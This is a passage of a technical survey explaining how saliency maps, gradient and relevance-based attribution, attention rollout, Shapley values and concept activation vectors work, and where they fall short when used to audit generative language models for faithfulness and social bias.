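# Saliency maps, feature attribution and concept activation vectors: how they work and where they fall short for generative language models

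## What the methods explain, and why they were built for classifiers

Saliency maps, feature attribution and concept activation vectors help explain what a neural network's output depends on. Researchers built them for classifiers, networks that take one input, such as a photograph or a film review, and return a score for each label on a fixed list. Language models return text instead, one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Someone who wants to know why a model wrote a particular sentence, or whether it writes differently about women and men, can still use these methods, but has to make several choices that are already fixed for a classifier.

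A classifier is a function that maps a fixed input to a short list of numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its effect on one chosen output number, such as the logit for "zebra". Some methods calculate the scores from the network's internal computations. Others remove or cover part of the input and measure how much the output changes.

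A saliency map displays such scores over the pixels of a picture or the words of a text, usually as a heat map. In its narrow sense, the term covers only maps made from gradients, for reasons covered in the history below.

A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a concept that people can name, such as stripes. Each layer of a network turns the input into a vector of numbers, called the layer's activation. A CAV is a direction in the space of one layer's activations that separates examples of the concept from other examples. An analyst can then test whether the score for "zebra" rises when activations move in that direction.

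### From pixels to words to concepts

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the gradient to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score of a given class.

The derivative for a pixel is the change in the class score divided by a very small change in that pixel's brightness, and the gradient is the list of derivatives for all pixels. If the score were 3*a* − 2*b* for two pixels *a* and *b*, the gradient would be (3, −2) for every picture and would describe the function completely apart from any constant. If the score were *a* × *b*, the gradient would be (5, 2) at *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, but would change with the pixel values. A real network's gradient also varies between pictures and describes only the effect of small changes to the current one, so Simonyan and colleagues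 treated the network as linear near that picture and used the size of each derivative as the pixel's saliency. Backpropagation, which is already used to compute gradients during training, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass.

The classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* were trained with labels, which tied each output unit to a class, so it was clear which output to differentiate. The paper points out that earlier work on an unsupervised network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find out which neuron went with which category.

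Also in 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used a more direct method, covering portions of the image and observing how the classifier's output changed. The two main families of attribution methods are still those that use gradients and those that remove parts of the input.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the gradient method to text, mostly to classifiers that label a sentence as positive or negative. A network represents each word as an embedding, a vector of numbers (60 in these sentiment models), so each word has 60 derivatives. On "I hate the movie", all three of their networks gave "hate" a high saliency. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network gave no saliency to the first clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. It labelled the second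 clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have led to the negative label, even though the saliency map didn't show this. Li and colleagues attributed the failure to the first derivative being only a rough approximation of a highly non-linear function.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made a different criticism in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They argued that people do not think in pixels, and that each saliency map covers only one picture. Someone studying zebras in general has to look through the maps one by one and cannot choose which concept they pick up. With their method, the analyst chooses the concept and supplies the examples (30 pictures were enough in one test). The result for a whole class is a single number, the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's inputs whose class score rises when activations move slightly along the CAV. The method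 was used to find social bias from the start. In widely used image networks, they found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had no gender labels to learn from.

Text generation saw little of this work. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, which introduces a software library for attributing generated text, blame a shortage of tools in part. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, suspect the sheer number of possible outputs. As late as 2026, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, describes the adaptation to text-writing models and outputs of several tokens as recent. Both reasons are probably right, but they are parts of a larger one. A classifier supplies four conditions that the methods rely on:

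1. One output number. "Why zebra?" points to one logit, and the scores explain that logit.
2. One pass through the network. The input goes in, the class scores come out, and the computation is over.
3. Input features that the model did not write. Pixels come from a camera and the words of a review from the reviewer, so credit always goes to something outside the model.
4. Labelled classes. "All the zebra pictures" is a definite set, and an analyst can average over it to say something about zebras in general.

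### How a language model writes

Language models are usually decoder-only transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, "Explanation" might be split into "Expl" and "anation". A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can process and generate, often tens of thousands, and a table holds one embedding for each token.

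From then on every token in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, and what a layer has added stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token at layer $\ell$ as

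$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of its two parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to mix information from those tokens' streams. It then adds the mixture to the token's own stream. Many heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, stacks 96 pairs of attention and feed-forward layers. Well before the last pair, the vector at the word "nurse" contains much information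 from other words.

To predict the next token, the model needs only the final vector of the last token. It normalises that vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then typically samples the next token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes. It adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

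Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from the rule of probability behind this loop. For a prompt $x$ and generated tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ it reads

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The network computes each factor on the right in one run. The tokens $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ are the generated prefix, the text the model has already produced when it predicts $y_t$.

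### What the loop breaks

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, observe that each step of the generation loop is a classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time. Any attribution method for classifiers will therefore produce scores for a single step.

The meaning of the scores is less clear because the vocabulary is so large. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2, an early language model, the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Gradient-based scores usually put the most weight on the last word before the prediction, here "from". This helps explain why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", where "dog" and "stop" matter. One logit combines evidence about grammar, number, tense and meaning, and so does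 a single set of scores. Ferrando and colleagues add that tokens with the same meaning compete for probability, so competition with "large" may partly determine the score for "big". People who ask for an explanation also seldom care about only one token. A letter of 200 tokens involves 200 predictions, and somebody has to decide which of them, or which sum of them, to treat as the output.

Because the network runs again for every token, the list of scores becomes a table, which Sarti and colleagues describe as a matrix with an entry for each input token and each generated token. A prompt of 50 tokens and an answer of 200 produce 29,900 scores, of which 19,900 measure the effect of generated tokens on later ones. Picking a token is a discrete step, so the gradient of a later logit is computed with the generated prefix held fixed. It measures how the prompt affects that logit given the prefix,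 but not how the prompt led to that prefix.

The generated prefix poses a separate problem because the model wrote it. Li and colleagues saw this in 2015, in a side experiment with a network that read a sentence and then reproduced it word by word. As the output grew, saliency moved away from the source sentence. When the network predicted "boring", the words it had just produced, "plot" and "is", had higher saliency than "boring" in the source. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) measures the same drift in Qwen3-4B, a modern model of modest size. The original text gets most of the attribution at first, but the model's own text matches it around the 25th generated token and receives about 55% by the 30th, which is roughly the length of one longish sentence. Attributing a sentence mostly to its own beginning may be accurate, but it rarely tells an auditor what they wanted to know.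 Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that analysts state in advance which tokens may receive credit and what they hold fixed.

Generative language models also lack labelled classes. The TCAV score for "zebra" averages over pictures that people have labelled as zebras, but there is no labelled set of prompts for which "warm" is the right next word, and with sampling the same prompt may produce "warm" on one run and "capable" on another. An image classifier also has one activation vector per picture at each layer, while a transformer's residual stream has one per token, so a concept test on a language model requires choosing which tokens to test.

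An auditor can recreate much of the classifier setting by asking a generative model for a verdict. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) does this with hate speech. Its prompt defines hate speech, gives an example text and asks whether the text fits the definition. The answer is yes or no, people, not the model, wrote the input, and the test examples have labels. If the model answers immediately, all four conditions hold nearly as well as they do for a film review. They weaken if the model writes out its reasoning first, because that puts generated text between the question and the answer. A clean result on verdicts also isn't evidence about the letters, stories and summaries that the same model writes.

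### Bias, and two standards for an explanation

An audit for social bias needs a testable definition of bias. A group cue is a word or name in the text that signals a person's race, gender, religion or other social group (*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* uses the term "sensitive tokens"). The swap test changes only the cue and compares the outputs. Individual unfairness is the resulting change in the output. Group fairness is a separate measure that compares how a model treats whole groups across a dataset.

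For a hate speech classifier, the swap test subtracts the probability of "toxic" for one version of the text from the probability for the other. Generated text has no equivalent class probability to subtract. If a user asks for a reference letter for Emily, a nurse, and then one for Greg, a nurse, the two letters will differ under sampling even if the name has no effect. The auditor therefore has to collect many letters for each name and compare some measured property, such as how often they mention competence. Names are also imprecise cues for gender, because the same name can hint at age and class. Some differences are appropriate, too, since a medical answer should change when "man" becomes "woman" in a question about pelvic pain.

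The test also cannot detect bias when the input has no cue to swap. Sarti and colleagues gave a translation model 49 Turkish sentences of the form "O bir [occupation]", meaning "he, she or it is a [occupation]". The Turkish pronoun has no gender. The model used "she" in 5 of the 49 English translations and never used a neutral form. The bias here is in the link between occupation and pronoun, so an analyst has to vary the occupation or compare the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" to find it.

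Explanations of such results have to be both plausible and faithful, and the two are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but doesn't describe what the model computed. Such an explanation may be worse than none. The same problem could arise in a bias audit, where a heat map that doesn't highlight the applicant's name would reassure people whether or not the name changed the outcome.

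Much of the early evidence for saliency maps concerned plausibility. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to enter a contest for locating objects in photographs, and their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with the winner's 29.9 percent. Their result was respectable for a network that had been trained without any information about where objects were. But the contest measured whether the maps agreed with people about an object's location. If the network had recognised sheep by the grass around them, faithful maps would have highlighted the grass and scored poorly.

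An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the map looked better, and would make better decisions, even though the maps have nothing to do with how the model works. (Sun treats usefulness as a separate, third standard called utility.) People also can't judge faithfulness by eye. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to test whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had each been to the model. They were right 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and were about as confident when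 they were wrong as when they were right.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it will always be wrong for some inputs, and a single counterexample is weak evidence against a method. They prefer to judge how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input, so a method that does well on film reviews still has to be tested on reference letters.

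## Scoring tokens from inside the network: gradients, relevance and attention

Several families of methods compute token scores from a language model's activations, attention weights and gradients. Most need only a few passes through the network and don't alter the text, so they take little compute. But each measures something narrower than how much a token mattered, and readers who don't know what a method measures can easily misread its heat map.

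### From a gradient to one score per token

Let $s$ be the output number under study, such as the logit for "she", and let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, a list of $d$ numbers. The plain gradient for that token is

$$g_t = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the smallest GPT-2, the gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding is a list of 768 derivatives. A heat map has room for only one number per token, and every way of reducing the list to one number loses information. Suppose a token has the gradient (3, −3). The derivatives sum to 0, even though a small change to either embedding value would move the logit. The mean has the same problem, since it is the sum divided by the number of derivatives, $d$, and it ranks the tokens identically. The gradient's length is about 4.2, but length is never negative, so a token that lowers the logit looks the same as one that raises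 it. In a bias audit, a map of lengths could mark an applicant's name as influential without showing whether the name made "brilliant" more or less likely.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses either the sum of absolute values (here 6) or the squared length (18). These scores also lose the sign, but adding those of "Expl" and "anation" gives a score for the whole word.

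Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$R_t = x_t \cdot g_t = \sum_{j=1}^{d} x_{t,j}\, g_{t,j}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input extends a practice used with linear models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly multiply a linear model's coefficients by the feature values to see what produced a prediction. For the function 3*a* − 2*b* at *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the products are 6 and −10, which add up to the output, −4. For the nonlinear function *a* × *b* at the same point, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 10 and 10, which add up to twice the output.

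Gradient times input is a signed score that measures how fast the logit changes as a token's embedding gets longer without changing direction. No edit to a sentence changes an embedding in this way. Replacing "Emily" with "Greg", for example, moves the embedding in another direction, and the logit can be very sensitive to that move even if gradient times input is zero.

Grad-CAM, a 2017 method for image networks, combines gradients and activations at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a set of coarse maps, each marking where some pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map and uses the average as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies, provided that positions in the convolutional layer still match positions in the picture.

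### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A network can be flat at exactly the point where an analyst measures its gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$$

The function is 0 at *x* = 0, rises with slope 1 until *x* = 1 and then stays at 1, which is called saturation. At *x* = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although the output has risen from 0 to 1.

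Softmax is a common cause of gradient saturation in language models. The derivative of a token's probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. If a model gives "she" a probability close to 1 as the next word, the gradients of that probability will usually be tiny, regardless of what led to the prediction. Explaining the logit instead avoids saturation from the softmax, but not saturation inside the network.

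Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along a path. The analyst chooses a baseline $x'$, a neutral input, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input. The score for input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from the baseline of 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output.

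Integrated Gradients scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The proof assumes that the model is a continuous function, which may not be true of a model that sends tokens to separate sub-networks ("experts"). Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and users can check the approximation by comparing the scores' total with the difference in outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 percent of that difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

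Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, not just the straight line, so Sundararajan and colleagues add further axioms, including implementation invariance and symmetry. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same scores if they return the same output for every input. Symmetry requires that two features get equal scores if they play the same role and have the same values, and the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

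*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods whose scores add up, cautions that such proofs don't free the method from assumptions, because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example in which two methods divide the credit differently. The function returns the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, while Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the features, give half to each. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

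### Baselines, and points that are no token

For a picture, a black image is a reasonable baseline because it is a valid input and contains no object. Text has no such neutral input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for each token, which doesn't correspond to any text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small magnitude, so a zero vector should represent the least important input. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists other options, including a padding token, a mask token, the average embedding or some unrelated text. The choice can change the scores dramatically because they divide up the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on the baseline.

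Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, present a case in which Integrated Gradients gives only zeros. The function is max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2), the input is (0, 0) and the baseline is (−1, −1). The function is flat along the whole path between them, so both inputs score zero, although raising *x*₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. Integrated Gradients divides the difference in output between baseline and input, and here that difference is 0. They count this as a failure of the method, but the fault lies with the baseline, at least for an analyst who wants to know what larger values would do.

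In a bias audit, the baseline could be the same prompt with the other group cue, such as Greg instead of Emily. If the two prompts differ only in that token, completeness means it gets the entire difference in the logit, and every other token gets zero. A swap test gives the same number with two runs of the model. A neutral baseline spreads credit over the whole prompt, but the name's score is then its share of the difference between this prompt and no prompt, which doesn't measure the effect of replacing Emily with Greg.

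The straight path passes through inputs that training never covered. Only a finite set of points in embedding space belongs to tokens, one for each entry in the vocabulary. The vector halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "nurse", for example, belongs to no token, and the path moves every token in the prompt through such points at the same time. Gradients there may have little to do with how the model treats real text. UDIG, a 2024 variant that Bau Lab describes, uses a curved path that stays closer to real embeddings, and it did better than the standard method on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

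Satisfying good axioms also doesn't guarantee a useful map. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. The tests used BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, to classify film reviews. Integrated Gradients had a correlation with leave-one-out of −0.05 on single sentences and 0.00 on full reviews. Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference because removing a token can produce unnatural text, but an auditor would still expect some agreement.

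### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each unit. The usual rule for a linear layer gives input $i$

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

where $z_i$ is the input's activation, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in unit $j$, $z_j$ is that unit's total and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a unit adds 6 from one input and −2 from another and has a relevance of 4, the inputs get 6 and −2. Relevance passes unchanged through functions that act on one number at a time. Apart from what the network's constant terms absorb, the total stays the same at every layer, so the token scores add up to the logit.

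Attention does not fit this rule. A linear unit computes a sum, so each term can receive credit for its share. An attention head multiplies weights by values, and the factors of a product have no separate shares. In 3 × 4, for example, neither factor contributes its own part of the 12. Softmax is even harder to handle because it divides by a total over all the tokens, which makes each attention weight depend on every token's raw score. It also produces equal, nonzero weights when every raw score is 0, so part of its output cannot be attributed to any of the scores.

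*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons simple gradient explanations are unreliable in transformers. Its version of LRP treats the attention weights and the standard deviation that normalisation divides by as constants. All the relevance then flows through the values, which carry the information a head copies, and none reaches the computations that determine where the head copies from. If a pronoun matters only because it directs attention to a name, this method can miss it.

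Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, include that computation. Their method gives each factor of a product half the relevance and handles softmax with a rule equivalent to gradient times input:

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ stands for the raw attention scores and $A$ for the weights after softmax. The rule can behave strangely. Suppose two tokens have equal raw scores, so that both weights are 0.5, and a relevance of 1 arrives at one of the weights. The rule passes on nothing if both raw scores are 0, but it passes on 5 and −5 if both are 10, even though the softmax weights and the rest of the forward pass are the same in both cases.

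You et al. found a similar problem in the rule for products. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule assigns the three inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. In both networks, setting any input to zero reduces the output from 24 to zero. AttnLRP therefore lacks implementation invariance. In two small image classifiers that computed the same function in a different order, its scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

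Which version of LRP is better depends on the test and the model. Achtibat et al. report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral and other transformers. You et al. compared AttnLRP with the version that holds attention weights constant, using leave-one-out as the reference on BERT. On single sentences, the constant-weight version did better, with a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

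Arras and colleagues scored tokens by how well they explain a model's preference for a singular or plural verb, then checked how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. They also tested ALTI-Logit, which adds up what each layer contributes to the last token's residual stream and traces the attention part back to individual tokens.

| Subject among the top two tokens (%) | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
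|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| Plain gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The plain gradient ties for first on BERT but is barely better than chance on Llama. Gradient times input is slightly worse than chance on GPT-2. The ranking of methods changes between model families, and Arras and colleagues cannot explain why, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

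The test also assumes that a model which gets the verb right did so because of the subject, although another plural word nearby might have helped. The scores also depend on which word is marked as the subject. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence as correct, even if it belonged to a different verb. When the right subjects were marked, ALTI-Logit's score on a related ranking measure for GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

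LRP for transformers may still be incomplete. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions ignore the positional encoding, which represents word order. This breaks the conservation of relevance and loses any relevance due to a token's position.

### Attention weights

Attention weights require no backward pass, and they already look like an explanation because each token gets one positive weight and the weights add up to one. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether they explain anything.

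Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions and combine the results with one attention layer. They argued that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They found that neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was just under 0.4 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For one negative review, the network put most of its attention on "waste", but weights constructed to favour "was" gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by 0.006.

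A simpler network, which processes each word separately before the attention layer, had correlations between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. The contrast is likely because a network that reads in both directions mixes information between words. Its vector at "was" already contains information about "waste", so moving attention from one to the other changes little.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on the definition of explanation and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights of a finished network while holding everything else fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

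- comparing the network with one that gives every word equal weight, since a task that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything;
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs with different random seeds;
- putting frozen attention weights into a simple diagnostic model to see whether they carry useful information;
- training an entire network to make the same predictions with different attention.

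Wiegreffe and Pinter found that networks can have misleading attention, but those networks' attention weights did poorly in the diagnostic model. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation, which is a weaker claim than that attention explains predictions.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) largely avoids the dispute, arguing that there is little reason to use attention to find out which input tokens a prediction depended on when other methods were designed for that purpose. This seems right for large language models. The 2019 experiments involved a single attention layer, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each. That produces 9,216 attention maps for one text, and none of them shows what the feed-forward layers do.

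Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, combines the maps across layers by multiplying them:

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\,\tilde{A}^{(\ell-1)}$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of attention weights at layer $\ell$, usually averaged over heads and adjusted for the residual stream. The product begins with each token pointing only to itself. Attention flow instead treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. Bau Lab notes that both methods agree better with gradients and with removing tokens than raw attention does. The agreement can still be very poor. You et al. found correlations of 0.08 and 0.04 between rollout and leave-one-out on their two sets of film reviews.

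In a model that writes text, rollout is also biased towards the start. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Suppose the second token gives 40 percent of its weight to the first and 60 percent to itself at every layer. Rollout then attributes 64 percent of the second token's weight to the first after two layers and 99.8 percent after twelve, whatever the two tokens mean.

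In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that a position deep in the network may no longer represent its original token. They compared the vectors at each position with the original embeddings and found that the similarity dropped substantially by the middle layers. They also shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically meaningful.

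They give no figures for these attention results, and the first is weaker evidence than it seems. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so similarity to the original embedding falls even if nothing has removed that embedding. If a vector of length 1 gains a perpendicular part of length 3, its cosine similarity to the original drops from 1 to 0.32, although the original is still fully present. The perturbation results are stronger evidence against attention maps, because they suggest that a map can look sensible when the tokens behind it are wrong. The objection applies less to scores for the input embeddings, where each position still belongs to one token.

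### HETA

Pramanik and colleagues designed HETA for models that write text. It combines three quantities into a score for the influence of token $i$ on the prediction at position $T$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i \to T) = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The first, $M_i$, is a form of attention rollout that also accounts for the size of the values each head copies, and it sums to one over all tokens. $S_i$ measures curvature, using the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) to estimate how quickly the gradient of the target's log-probability changes with the token's embedding. $I_i$ measures how far masking the token shifts the prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the token. The experiments set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

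Curvature often vanishes in the same places as the gradient, although HETA includes it because gradients can vanish where a token still matters. In the example max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2), every second derivative at (0, 0) is also zero. For the smooth function log(1 + *eᶻ*), which the paper also uses, the slope at *z* = −5 is 0.0067 and the curvature is 0.0066. In such regions, HETA has to rely on the masking term to detect that a token matters. All three quantities are also non-negative, so HETA cannot show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely. Because $M_i$ multiplies everything else, a token with little rollout gets a low score even if masking it changes the prediction completely.

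Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine baselines on four models ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. The baselines included Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, but no version of LRP. On Soft-NC, which measures how the output shifts when the analyst perturbs the input according to the scores, HETA reached 10.3 for GPT-J on a test with distracting sentences, while the next best method reached 2.05. They write that ReAgent consistently came second, but in their own results for this test, ReAgent (1.68) came behind two other baselines.

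A further measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), can't be right as reported. Each test text joins a story passage to a science passage that answers a question. DSA adds up the scores on the relevant science tokens and subtracts the scores on the story, after scaling all the scores for the text to add up to one. Since HETA's scores are never negative, its DSA has to lie between −1 and 1. The paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10. Either the calculation or the scaling must differ from the description, and until that is settled the DSA results cannot support even a ranking of the methods. (The relevant tokens were ones that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 had marked, although the paper sometimes calls the labels human.)

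HETA's lead is much smaller on more established tests. When the analyst deletes tokens in order of importance, HETA scores 0.60, compared with 0.59 for GiLOT, another method for generative models, and 0.52 for Integrated Gradients. The reported scores vary by up to 0.04 between runs.

The best evidence for HETA comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the prediction. For GPT-J, HETA's ranking of the tokens correlated at 0.78 with these effects, compared with 0.49 for rollout and 0.41 for plain gradients. The result is worth replicating with AttnLRP included.

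An auditor would also need to measure HETA's running time again. The paper reports 455 seconds per 1,000 texts for GPT-J at both 512 and 1,024 tokens, but HETA masks every token separately, so doubling the length should at least double the time.

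## Scoring tokens by removing or replacing text

Some attribution methods remove or replace part of the text and run the model again. They work on any model whose input an analyst can edit, and they measure the effects of real edits rather than tiny changes to an embedding. But a token's score depends on what replaces it and on which other words are present.

### The "not good" example

Occlusion removes or covers one part of the input at a time. For text, this gives the leave-one-out score:

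$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f$ is the output number under study and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives 0 to an empty text, −0.2 to "not", 0.8 to "good" and −0.6 to "not good". Removing "not" raises the score from −0.6 to 0.8, so "not" gets an attribution of −1.4. Removing "good" raises the score from −0.6 to −0.2, so "good" gets −0.4. The two attributions add up to −1.8, three times the classifier's score for the phrase.

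Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the form that is easiest to calculate by hand: add the words one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average each word's changes over all possible orders. With the two words "not" and "good", if "not" comes first, it changes the score by −0.2, and "good" then changes it by −0.4. If "good" comes first, it changes the score by +0.8, and "not" then changes it by −1.4. The averages are −0.8 for "not" and +0.2 for "good", which add up to −0.6, the total change in either order.

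Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the same average as a sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all words, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores satisfy completeness, an absent word gets zero, and a word's score never falls if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context.

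The two methods give "good" opposite signs because they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting "good" from this phrase, which would make the text less negative. The Shapley value averages over contexts, including one where "good" stands alone and is strongly positive. The phrase scores 1.2 lower than the sum of its two words' separate effects. Leave-one-out adds the full −1.2 to each word's score, while the Shapley value adds half to each. The leave-one-out score is the one needed for deciding whether to cut the word, and the Shapley value is the one needed for dividing the phrase's score between its words.

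### LIME and KernelSHAP

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the length of the text. The formula requires the model's output on every subset of the words, and a 20-word text has just over a million subsets. Fitting a simple model to a sample of subsets takes much less computation.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each damaged text, and fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from which words are present:

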